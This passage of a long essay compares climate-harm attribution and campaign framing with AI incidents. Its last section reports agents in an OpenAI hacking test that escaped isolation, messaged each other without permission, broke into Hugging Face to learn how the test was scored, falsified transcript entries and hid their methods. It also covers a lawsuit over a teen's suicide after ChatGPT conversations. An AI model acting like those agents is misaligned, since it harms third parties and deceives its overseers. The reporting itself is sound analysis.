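The quick gains also come mostly from cleaner air. Closing a coal plant doesn't make a town cooler, but it can improve the air within days. In 1986 a labour dispute shut a steel mill in Utah Valley for about a year. Arden Pope studied the valley's hospital records and found that preschool children were admitted to hospital with bronchitis or asthma about twice as often when the mill was running. Cleaner air understandably appeals to climate campaigners, who can rarely offer their supporters such a quick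 result.

### From a temperature curve to a death toll

The victims of warming itself are harder to count, because doctors rarely mention heat on a death certificate. If an old man with a weak heart dies on a hot night, the certificate will probably give heart disease as the cause. Researchers therefore estimate the number of deaths.

They start with years of daily death records for a city and work out how the risk of dying rises as the day gets hotter. They apply that curve to the summer's actual temperatures. Then they subtract the local warming that attribution methods assign to human emissions, apply the same curve to the cooler temperatures, and count the difference. In simplified form:

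Deaths due to warming = B × Σ [R(T) − R(T − Δ)]

B is the number of people who die on a mild day, R(T) is the risk of dying at temperature T relative to a mild day, Δ is the warming, and Σ is the sum over all the days.

Suppose 100 people die in a city on a mild day, and warming has added 2 °C. Heat there kills nobody at 22 °C, but raises deaths by 4% at 24 °C, 10% at 26 °C, 20% at 28 °C and 35% at 30 °C. A four-day heatwave would then look like this:

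| Actual temperature | Heat deaths | Heat deaths if 2 °C cooler | Due to warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 4 | 0 | 4 (100%) |
| 26 °C | 10 | 4 | 6 (60%) |
| 28 °C | 20 | 10 | 10 (50%) |
| 30 °C | 35 | 20 | 15 (43%) |
| Total | 69 | 34 | 35 (51%) |

Warming causes the most deaths on the hottest day, but it accounts for a smaller share of heat deaths when the heat is more extreme, as in Britain's June heatwave.

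### Europe's summers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) applied this method to heat deaths in 854 European cities from June to August 2025. They estimated 24,404 deaths (95% interval 21,968 to 26,806) and attributed about 16,500 of them, or 68% (64 to 71%), to human-caused warming (Grantham Institute, *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled*, 2025).

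Official death records weren't available yet, so the researchers estimated these deaths from the temperatures. They assumed that the same number of people would normally die each day, which may have made the total too low, according to LSHTM's *Climate change-driven summer heat caused 16,500 additional deaths across Europe, study estimates* (2025). But they used deaths up to 2019 to work out how temperature affects mortality, so the total could be too high if people have since got better at coping with heat.

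The next summer was the hottest on record in western Europe. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimated in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* that heat killed 50,391 people in the same cities (46,026 to 53,878). They attributed 32,619 of those deaths (26,078 to 38,237), or 65% (53 to 73%), to warming. Nearly a third of the deaths came in the fortnight from 17 June, when the heat was especially severe and the share due to warming fell to 57%. The share was highest, at about 80%, in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland, where the summer was comparatively cool and temperatures would barely have become dangerous without warming. So campaigners shouldn't use the percentage to show which country suffered most.

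The same team made a similar point in a study of earlier summers. Qazinform's *Climate change linked to more than half of heat related deaths* reports that the team estimated 28,462 heat deaths in 2003, 42% of them due to warming, and 24,572 in 2025, 68% of them due to warming. By these estimates, warming caused more deaths in 2025 than in 2003, roughly 16,700 compared with 12,000, even though heat killed fewer people overall.

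These figures are also easy to misquote. NDTV's headline, *Study Reveals Climate Change Responsible For 50,000 Heat Deaths Across Europe*, attributes every heat death in 2026 to climate change, although the article gives the correct figure. A campaigner who copied the headline would overstate the number by more than half.

### One named death

Nobody can identify those 32,619 people, but the best-known British air pollution case had a named victim, Ella Kissi-Debrah. She lived about 30 metres from the South Circular, a busy road in south-east London, and died after an asthma attack in February 2013, when she was nine. She had been to hospital nearly 30 times in three years.

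The first inquest into Ella's death, in 2014, didn't mention air pollution. Her mother Rosamund, a teacher, campaigned for another. Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist, compared Ella's hospital admissions with readings from nearby pollution monitors and found that her emergencies tended to coincide with spikes in pollution. The High Court quashed the first verdict in 2019, and in December 2020 a second coroner, Philip Barlow, listed exposure to air pollution as a cause of her death, which no British coroner had done before. He found that most of the pollution came from traffic, that the authorities had failed to bring nitrogen dioxide down to the legal limit, and that nobody had told her mother of the danger.

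This is close to the kind of case Keck and Sikkink thought campaigns could win, with a named child, a short chain of causes and public bodies that had failed to meet a legal limit. Holgate could make the connection partly because Ella had been ill so many times that he could compare her bad days with her good ones. Someone who dies in a single heatwave leaves no series of illnesses to compare.

But the case was about nitrogen dioxide and fine particles, not carbon dioxide, and measures that cut carbon dioxide can even increase other pollutants. From 2001 Britain taxed new cars according to their carbon dioxide emissions, which encouraged people to buy diesels, which emitted more nitrogen dioxide. The tax may therefore have made the air outside Ella's home slightly worse.

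Barlow asked the government to set binding limits on fine particles in line with World Health Organization guidelines. In 2023 ministers set a target for England of 10 micrograms per cubic metre by 2040, twice the level the organization recommended at the time.

### What the health frame does to an audience

The first tests of presenting climate change as a health problem were encouraging but small. *Reframing climate change as a public health issue* (Maibach, Nisbet and colleagues, 2010) asked 70 Americans to mark the helpful and confusing parts of an essay on climate and health. Most kinds of reader responded well, and seemed to especially like the parts about how particular policies would improve people's health.

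In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article presenting climate change as a threat to the environment, to public health or to national security. The health article was the most likely to make people feel hopeful. The security article may have angered readers who already doubted or dismissed climate change, which is a reason to doubt that talk of security would win over conservatives. However, people who feel hopeful after reading an article would not necessarily accept a carbon tax.

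A later experiment did ask about policy. Dasandi, Graham and Hudson (2022), in *Positive, Global, and Health or Environment Framing Bolsters Public Support*, describe how they and their colleagues showed messages to 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the UK and the US. They randomly varied four features of each message:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Tone | Opportunity, threat |
| Theme | Health, environment, economy, migration |
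| Scale | Individual, community, national, global |
| Time | Now, 2030, 2050 |

The features combine into 96 possible messages, and the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature by averaging across them. Health and environmental messages both raised support for climate policy, so a campaign that swaps one for the other may gain little. In an earlier version of the paper, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues reported that the economic theme had no effect and the migration theme lowered support. A better argument for using the health theme is that it also raised support among people who weren't concerned about climate change.

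The swap looks more useful in the United States, where environmental messages reduced support and economic ones increased it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Researchers discover how to frame climate communications* (2022).

Messages about the present did better than messages about the future, but global messages did better than individual ones, which is awkward for campaigners who want to talk about one person's asthma. "Heat is killing people around the world" may therefore be a better line than "heat could kill you".

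Not every experiment has found that a health message helps. In a study of Americans by Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath, arguments for cutting emissions based on health, the economy or community life increased support no more than the usual argument about climate risks. The research as a whole is consistent with health messages having a small average effect that varies between countries, much like the effect of making the harm feel closer.

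Health workers may matter more than the wording, since people trust them. In a Gallup poll in late 2024, 76% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses as high or very high, compared with 8% for members of Congress. Doctors scored 53%, down from 77% in 2020, so even a respected profession can lose trust quickly. People who trust a nurse about a child's breathing may also not trust her about energy policy, so she will be most convincing when she talks about what she has seen at work.

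### When support stops at clean air

If a campaign persuades people that dirty air is killing their children, they may ask only for clean air. A government can provide that through filters on power stations, cleaner engines and moving factories out of town, without cutting carbon dioxide emissions. China cut its fine-particle pollution by about two-fifths between 2013 and 2021, a large gain for public health, but its carbon dioxide emissions rose over the same period. Some of these particles also reflect sunlight, so removing them without cutting greenhouse gases makes the planet warm slightly faster.

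Heat deaths also give people a reason to protect themselves before supporting climate policy. In Grist's *Europe’s hottest summer ever was also its deadliest* (2026), Kai Chen of Yale University says the attributed deaths show people that climate change is "not a distant threat anymore". But his research suggests that air conditioning can cut heat deaths by more than half. A frightened pensioner would be sensible to buy an air conditioner before supporting a carbon tax, because only the air conditioner will protect her next summer.

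### The endangerment finding

The United States built much of its climate regulation on a health claim. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) refusal to decide whether greenhouse gases were dangerous. In 2009 the agency concluded that six of them endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limits on emissions from vehicles, power stations, and oil and gas facilities. It let the agency act under the Clean Air Act without a new climate law from Congress, but a later administration could attack all those limits at once by withdrawing the finding.

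The EPA published its repeal on 18 February 2026 and also scrapped the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. When it proposed the repeal in 2025, it argued that climate science was too uncertain. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the agency gave different reasons for the final decision: that the Act doesn't cover pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Brasher and Malone (2026), in *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA’s Repeal*, add that the agency considers the link between vehicle emissions and public health too indirect.

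So the EPA could rely on the long causal chain and the smallness of each contribution, as the Scarborough gas company had, without having to deny that heat kills people. Its argument also depends on separating claims about local pollution from claims about climate change, which health campaigners tend to combine. The agency says the Act is for local pollution, such as exhaust that makes a child wheeze, so a campaign that talks mostly about asthma does little to show that the Act covers carbon dioxide.

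Health groups led by the American Public Health Association sued on the day of publication, and 24 states followed in March. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) describes a potential conflict with the Supreme Court's 2007 decision. But if the courts agree that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases, future administrations won't be able to use the Act to regulate them either.

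The repeal took effect in April. On 5 October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it while a group of young people challenge it (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the repeal is lawful. By then the EPA had also repealed limits on power stations, and a group of states and cities led by New York had sued over that repeal too (Setty, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, 2026).

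States can't easily fill the gap. New York passed a law to make large fossil fuel companies pay $75 billion over 25 years towards adapting to climate change, but federal courts ruled in 2026 that federal law overrides it. Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) reports that one judge thought the repeal made no difference, because Congress had left the EPA to decide whether to regulate these emissions. New York has appealed.

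## Naming thresholds and declaring emergencies

Warming gets worse gradually, so there is never a particular day when a government has to act. Campaigners have tried to create such a day by naming temperatures beyond which parts of the planet may not recover, counting down the years to a target, and asking governments to declare an emergency.

### How a coral reef could tip

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, Armstrong McKay (2022) compares it to pushing a ball up a seesaw. If you stop before the pivot, the ball rolls back, but after the pivot it keeps rolling without a push. The change can be slow. An ice sheet can take thousands of years to collapse after it tips.

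Warm-water corals would change much faster. They get most of their food from algae living in their tissue, and in very hot water they expel the algae and turn white, which scientists call bleaching. Researchers measure the heat stress by multiplying the number of degrees above the historical average for the warmest month by the number of weeks it lasts (Vogt-Vincent 2026, *Global coral reef collapse is not inevitable*). If that average was 28 °C, four weeks at 29 °C make four "degree heating weeks", which is roughly enough for mass bleaching, according to *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points*. If the sea then warms by one degree, the same spell of weather brings four weeks at 30 °C, or eight degree heating weeks.

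A reef can recover from one heatwave. Suppose live coral covers 30% of a reef, a heatwave kills half the coral, and cover then grows by three percentage points a year. Cover returns to 30% in five years. But if heatwaves come every two years, it falls to about 8% after the third.

So far this is only a decline, and cooler water would reverse it. The reef has tipped if something stops it from recovering even after the water cools. Seaweed can prevent recovery by growing over the dead coral, which leaves young corals nowhere to settle.

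### Ranges, not lines

Armstrong McKay and nine colleagues reviewed more than 220 papers and identified 16 parts of the climate system that could tip. For each they estimated the global warming that would probably trigger it, with a lower and an upper bound. Some of their estimates were:

| What could tip | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 °C | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
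| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Warm-water corals | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Abrupt permafrost thaw | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.3 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0 °C | 3.5 °C | 6.0 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4 °C | 4.0 °C | 8.0 °C |

Armstrong McKay and his colleagues called a tipping point "possible" once warming passes the lowest estimate of its threshold, and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. By that standard, five were already possible in 2022, and four become likely at 1.5 °C. But these thresholds are expert judgments, and Armstrong McKay called the work "inevitably subjective" in Tandon (2022), *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger ‘multiple’ tipping points*. In the same article, Sebastian Bathiany, a climate scientist who wasn't involved in the work, warned against treating the ranges as a statistical assessment.

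*Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim that coral reefs were passing their tipping point, with warming at about 1.4 °C. The report put that point at 1.2 °C, with a range of 1 to 1.5 °C, according to the National Oceanography Centre (2025). The claim depends partly on this central estimate being lower than the 2022 one. By the 2022 figures, reefs at 1.4 °C were in danger but not yet likely to tip.

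The world had already passed 1.2 °C of warming when the previous report came out in 2023. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) explain that they became more confident after 2024, when warming exceeded 1.5 °C, and after a bleaching event exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to dangerous heat. They say not everything is lost, but think reefs will survive at a meaningful scale only if warming falls back below 1.2 °C.

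Vogt-Vincent disagrees. Degree heating weeks compare the sea with a fixed historical temperature, so forecasts based on them assume that corals never adapt. If a reef adapted to tolerate one more degree, the eight degree heating weeks in the example would do only as much harm as four did before. Corals already survive heat that killed many of them half a century ago. Using models that include evolution, he and his colleagues found that reefs could start recovering after 2050 if warming stops at 2 °C, though prospects in the Atlantic are worse.

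The dispute is largely about how fast corals can adapt, which nobody knows yet. A campaigner who announces that the reefs have tipped is taking one side of an open scientific question. Campaigners don't need to do this, because the case for cutting emissions is strong either way, and both sides want rapid cuts.

### How a target became a deadline

A tipping point is a physical threshold, while 1.5 °C is a target that governments negotiated, largely because small island states pressed for it. A campaign deadline is a date that campaigners choose to get people to act. In 2018 people badly confused the three.

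*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how a temperature target became a deadline. Because warming is nearly proportional to total emissions, researchers could convert the target into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding the target. Dividing the budget by annual emissions gives the time left. In its 2018 report on 1.5 °C, the IPCC estimated that people could emit another 420 billion tonnes and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below the target. At 42 billion tonnes a year, they would use up that budget in ten years.

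The famous "twelve years" came from a related estimate in the same report. If warming continued at its current rate, it would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018. Headline writers presented the earliest date as the deadline for avoiding catastrophe. Two research institutes, in Canada and Germany, put countdown clocks on their websites.

The deadline appealed because everyone knows what it is like to run out of time, while few people have any feeling for a billion tonnes of gas. But the twelve years measured how soon the world might miss a target, and the IPCC hadn't found that anything in particular would happen at that point. Myles Allen, who worked on the 2018 report, publicly warned protesters against the slogan.

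Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which many participants in the UN climate talks, like the protesters, confused the negotiated targets with tipping points. They also found the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" in the press and in scientific papers. The mistake is understandable, since four of the central estimates from 2022 are exactly the Paris target of 1.5 °C. But each of the four ranges is at least a degree wide, so we can learn very little from the match about what happens at 1.5 °C.

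### From Darebin to a billion people

In December 2016 the council of Darebin, in suburban Melbourne, became the first government to declare a climate emergency. Such a declaration is usually a motion declaring climate change an emergency. It often includes a date for reaching net zero emissions and an instruction to officials to write a plan, but it rarely gives anyone emergency powers.

Few places followed before the IPCC's report, the school strikes and the arrival of Extinction Rebellion. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a British group, blocked roads in central London and demanded that the government declare an emergency. The UK parliament declared one on 1 May, in a motion that didn't bind ministers. By the end of 2019, more than 1,200 national and local governments had made declarations, and by August 2022 the number had reached 2,252, in 39 countries. They included 18 national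 governments and covered over a billion people. According to Newswise, the school strikes influenced local authorities' decisions.

By the time campaigners were pressing for emergency declarations, scientists had linked many disasters to emissions, so the campaign can't show how well declaring an emergency works when harm is still only a forecast.

### What the declarations changed

The clearest result was more plans and targets. Britain's National Audit Office found in 2021 that 91% of English local authorities had made some commitment to cut emissions, such as a declaration, a target or an action plan. More than a third of the larger ones had promised to decarbonise their whole area by 2030.

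Councils that declared climate emergencies had little chance of delivering the promised emissions cuts alone. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, estimates that local authorities directly control only 2 to 5% of emissions in their areas, though they can influence about a third. A council can insulate its offices and buy electric vans, but most of the boilers and cars in its area belong to other people. In 2023 the campaign group Climate Emergency UK scored every council in the country on what it had done, and the average score was 32%.

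Researchers have more trouble finding an effect of emergency declarations on budgets. A council that hires a climate officer after declaring an emergency might have hired one anyway, since councillors who vote for declarations tend to be those who already want to spend money on the problem.

The effect on emissions is even harder to measure. Comparing councils that made declarations with those that didn't would partly measure how green they already were. The pandemic also cut emissions almost everywhere within months of the 2019 wave, and cleaner power stations lowered them even in places that hadn't made declarations. So there is no good basis for saying whether declarations cut emissions.

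Two national declarations from 2019 show why a campaign shouldn't count the vote as a victory. Britain adopted a legal target of net zero by 2050 eight weeks after its parliament declared an emergency, but the government had already asked for advice on such a target the previous autumn. Canada's House of Commons declared an emergency on 17 June, and the next day the government approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline.

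### Whether alarming words persuade people

In May 2019 the *Guardian* told its journalists to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change". Experiments suggest the wording makes little difference to readers. Danielle Goldwert and three colleagues randomly assigned 6,132 people in 63 countries to one of ten terms, including "climate crisis" and "global warming", and asked how willing they were to take action. The choice of term had no detectable effect on their willingness.

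Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart tested "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in news coverage shown to Americans. Neither term made readers more engaged with the issue than "climate change" did, and in one case "climate emergency" made the story seem less credible. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that "climate change" and "global warming" were more familiar and more concerning to Americans than the newer terms.

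These experiments test a single exposure, so they can't rule out a slower effect from years of hearing the word "emergency". They do suggest that a campaign shouldn't spend much effort getting a newspaper to change its style guide.

Tipping-point messages have done little better. Kopp and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people read that climate change would proceed steadily and others read about tipping points. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or whether they thought action would help. In Norway, Christina Nadeau and colleagues found that information about tipping points raised concern slightly more than general information about climate change did.

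A British survey gives some reason for caution, because people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general and were more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. That fits the 63-country study, in which a frightening message seemed to lower policy support among doubters.

### The case against cliff edges

Climate scientists took up the phrase "tipping point" after Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* came out in 2000. James Hansen used it in a lecture in 2005, and Tim Lenton and Hans Joachim Schellnhuber used it in a commentary two years later. They wanted governments to act as well as to understand the physics. Most of what they warned of hadn't happened, so naming thresholds, unlike declaring emergencies, began as a way to talk about a forecast.

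Kopp told Grist that the phrase may have made sense then, but that people can now see dangerous climate change by opening a newspaper. Governments tend to act after a disaster that everyone notices, as New York did on flood protection after Hurricane Sandy, but nobody will notice the day the West Antarctic ice sheet becomes certain to collapse.

Kopp and colleagues also argue that the phrase implies more precision than the science supports. If scientists knew that the ice sheets would tip at exactly 1.50 °C, it would be worth almost any effort to stop at 1.49 °C, perhaps even spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The ranges in the 2022 study are too wide to make that case for any particular temperature. The Atlantic circulation may not even have a single threshold. In some climate models, it collapses in one run but not in another with identical emissions.

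Lenton replied that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers of the critique might conclude they don't exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. He also complained that climate researchers were arguing with each other instead of with a well-organised opposition.

His appeal to experience is weak evidence, as campaigners' impressions usually are. The defenders have a stronger argument about overshoot, exceeding a temperature target and later coming back below it. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, point out that crossing a threshold doesn't automatically tip a system, and that how long temperatures stay above it matters. Armstrong McKay estimates that the big ice sheets would tip only after a few decades above their thresholds. Someone who knew only that every tenth of a degree does more damage would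 miss this reason to bring temperatures back down quickly. So tipping points are useful for planning, even if they are a poor way to rouse the public.

The main worry about deadlines is that people will stop listening when one passes without a disaster. Asayama and colleagues expect cynicism because climate damage is more likely to be gradual or intermittent than sudden. They also fear that governments will concentrate on hitting a number and neglect whether their policies are fair, and they think deadlines appeal mostly to people who are already worried. The school strikes are some evidence in favor of deadlines. Asayama and colleagues concede that the deadline may have increased people's sense of urgency, and a movement needs people who are already worried to turn up.

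Critics say emergency declarations narrow politics. Patterson, Wyborn and colleagues (2021), in *The political effects of emergency frames in sustainability*, reviewed the social science on whether describing a problem as an emergency helps. They found that it can focus attention, build support and push a slow political system to act, but can also exclude some people from the decision and favour quick fixes over lasting changes. They recommend enough "productive friction" to hold politicians' attention without overwhelming anyone, and conclude in Utrecht University's *Declaring sustainability issues as emergencies* that emergency language should be one tool among several.

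The declaration campaign's website presented this review as evidence of its success in key areas (Climate Emergency Declaration's *Study about the political effects of declaring a climate emergency*). That reading is generous, given how much weight the paper gives to the risks. But the fear that declarations would open the way to authoritarian government looks exaggerated so far, because most declarations have been too weak to threaten anyone's liberty.

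### When the date passes

Several deadlines set by climate campaigners have already passed. In 2017 seven prominent figures warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising or even stayed level after 2020. When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen next.

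Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose again. The warning now looks roughly right about 1.5 °C, but even an accurate deadline can harm a campaign. If people believed that 2020 was the last chance, a campaigner who wants their help in 2021 has to explain why acting is still worthwhile.

In 2024, the world had its first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, at about 1.55 °C according to the World Meteorological Organization. The Paris goal refers to an average over many years, so one hot year didn't breach it. The year was terrible for corals, but there was no sudden change that people could have recognised as a tipping point. Kopp had worried that if people thought scientists had called 1.5 °C a tipping point and then saw nothing happen, they might not believe the next warning. He and his colleagues present this loss of trust as a hypothesis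 to test. The research they cite on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, and it may not apply to climate warnings because people find out within hours or days whether a weather warning was right.

Governments have begun to treat the target as something they can miss and return to. The failed COP31 text treated an overshoot as likely and acknowledged the need to limit its size and length, according to the Mail & Guardian. Asayama and colleagues had predicted something like this in 2019. A government facing a carbon deadline can cut emissions or give itself more time by promising to remove the excess carbon dioxide later. Axios' *The dangers of "overshooting" the Paris climate targets* (2024) reports that three British scientists, including the former IPCC head Robert Watson, consider it a mistake to bet on unproven technologies for carbon removal.

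The geographer Mike Hulme, one of Asayama's co-authors, has written that the 1.5 °C goal "painted the world into a dangerous corner", and told Grist that it was always practically impossible. That seems too harsh. Admitting an overshoot does give governments an excuse, but denying it would leave campaigners defending a limit that measured temperatures had already passed. A commitment to keep the overshoot small and short at least gives campaigners something to hold governments to.

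### Wording that survives the crossing

Campaigners can test a threshold by writing what they will say the day after the world crosses it. If they would have to withdraw the claim or quietly choose a new date, they should change the wording.

| Wording that fails | Wording that survives |
|---|---|
| "1.5 °C is the point of no return." | "Governments promised to try to stop at 1.5 °C. Each tenth of a degree does more damage, below that figure and above it." |
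| "We have twelve years to save the planet." | "To keep that promise, the world has to cut emissions by almost half by 2030. The longer it takes, the hotter it gets." |
| "The coral reefs have tipped." | "Most reefs have already been through heat that can kill them. Less warming will save more of them." |

The wording on the right follows Kopp and colleagues' advice to describe 1.5 °C as a policy benchmark meant to limit harm. When scientists do know of a physical threshold, a campaign should give its range, what would happen and how long it would take. An example is "Somewhere between 1 and 3 °C, the West Antarctic ice sheet could start a collapse lasting centuries." This is clumsier than a countdown, but a single year's temperature can't prove it false.

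"Every tenth of a degree matters" lacks the urgency of a deadline. It is equally true every day, so it gives a minister no reason to act today rather than later. Campaigners can recover some of the urgency by tying a date to a decision instead of a disaster, such as a parliamentary vote in March or a company's promise to close a coal plant by 2030. If the plant is still running after that date, the company has broken its promise, and nobody has grounds to say that the scientists raised a false alarm.

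## Whether AI incidents can do the work of attributed disasters

Climate campaigners who warn about the next century can point to last summer's heat deaths, and people who warn about advanced AI can point to incidents such as a break-in by AI agents or a death that followed conversations with a chatbot. But an incident supports the larger warning only if someone can show what caused it and how it connects to the feared catastrophe.

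### Two chains, link by link

AI incidents seem easier to trace to a source than climate disasters, but harder to connect to the larger harm that campaigners warn about. A heatwave is a smaller case of the more frequent and severe heat that scientists forecast, but researchers need statistics to link it to emissions. An AI system usually belongs to one company, which can look up what the system did, but people disagree about whether its misbehaviour is evidence of a coming catastrophe.

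| Case | Who contributed | How to show the cause | Link to the forecast catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwave | Nearly everyone who burns fuel | Compare with a simulated cooler world | Close for heat |
| Intrusion by AI agents | Usually one company | Read the logs | Disputed |
| Death after chatbot conversations | One company, among other possible causes | Read the chat log and learn about the person's life | Weak |
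| Fewer jobs for young workers | Many AI developers and employers | Compare groups of workers | Weak |

Only the intrusion fits the contrast well. The contrast also oversimplifies the climate side, because a heatwave in Britain is poor evidence about when the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse.

### The July intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work in isolation, but some got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed much of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found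 that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and about 700 of these took part in the attack.

They could also assign responsibility to specific models, more precisely than any heatwave study can assign it. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

But that precision depended on OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models had carried out the hack. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If OpenAI had kept poor records or not disclosed what it found, Hugging Face might never have known who attacked it.

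The records weren't entirely trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, agents had falsified some entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Weather records also contain errors, but here the agents being studied had introduced some of the errors themselves.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, stressing that this was her personal view. The case for that view is strong. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Many also wanted to hide how they had gone about their tasks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment (getting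 AI systems to do what people intend) as much as of security. OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May.

Others can read the same events as a test gone wrong. The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were under reduced safeguards. An estimated 30 to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, OpenAI mainly needs to write better tests and run them more securely.

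The two sides agree about most of the facts. The impossible tasks explain why agents started looking for a way to cheat, but not why nearly all of them carried on once they knew the attack was off limits. The lack of malice isn't very reassuring, because people who worry about losing control of AI mostly expect it to do harm while pursuing some ordinary goal. But breaking rules to pass a test does not show that the agents would try to seize power, let alone that they could.

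To connect the intrusion to a catastrophe, investigators would need to know whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. All three questions were outside the scope that Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI. The link to catastrophe is disputed partly for that reason and partly because it is hard to study.

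### A death and its chat log

In 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. The seven claims in their *First Amended Complaint* include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. Like the inquest into Ella Kissi-Debrah's death, the case comes close to what Keck and Sikkink thought campaigners needed.

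The chat log shows what Adam and the chatbot wrote to each other, but not what he would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. *Raine v. OpenAI* therefore depends heavily on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that in California, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, such a factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. Conduct usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so the jury has to consider a counterfactual about one boy, as climate researchers do about the planet.

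OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In a filing quoted in the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, if anything could be called a cause. According to a law firm's article, *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, the company also pointed to risk factors that predated the conversations and to the full chat history. Part of the Raines' answer is that a company should design its product for misuse it can foresee. That is a good argument about fault, but they still have to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference.

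An expert could analyse Ella's illnesses as a series because she fell ill repeatedly, but a suicide happens only once. Statistics about other users wouldn't show whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide either. If heavy users of chatbots had a higher suicide rate, that might be because people in distress are more likely to confide in a chatbot. Even a reliable estimate of the extra risk would describe a group of users rather than explain a single death, just as the fraction of attributable risk describes a set of heatwaves.

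Some of the other lawsuits involve a longer causal chain. In one, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a gunman's decisions come between the chatbot and the victims. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that month that it was still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible.

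A victory for the Raines would address one kind of present AI harm, but it would do little to show that people might lose control of much more capable systems. Ella's mother could have won everything she asked for without slowing climate change. Similarly, a government could require chatbots to check users' ages and refer people in crisis to a helpline, and companies could comply while training agents as risky as those that attacked Hugging Face. Campaigners on advanced AI can fairly support families like the Raines, but they shouldn't present Adam's death as a small version of the catastrophe they fear.

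### Young workers and remote work

Job losses are much more like climate harm. No log records the graduate an employer decided not to hire, and she can't tell whether AI influenced the decision.

In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to estimate that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs had not fallen similarly.

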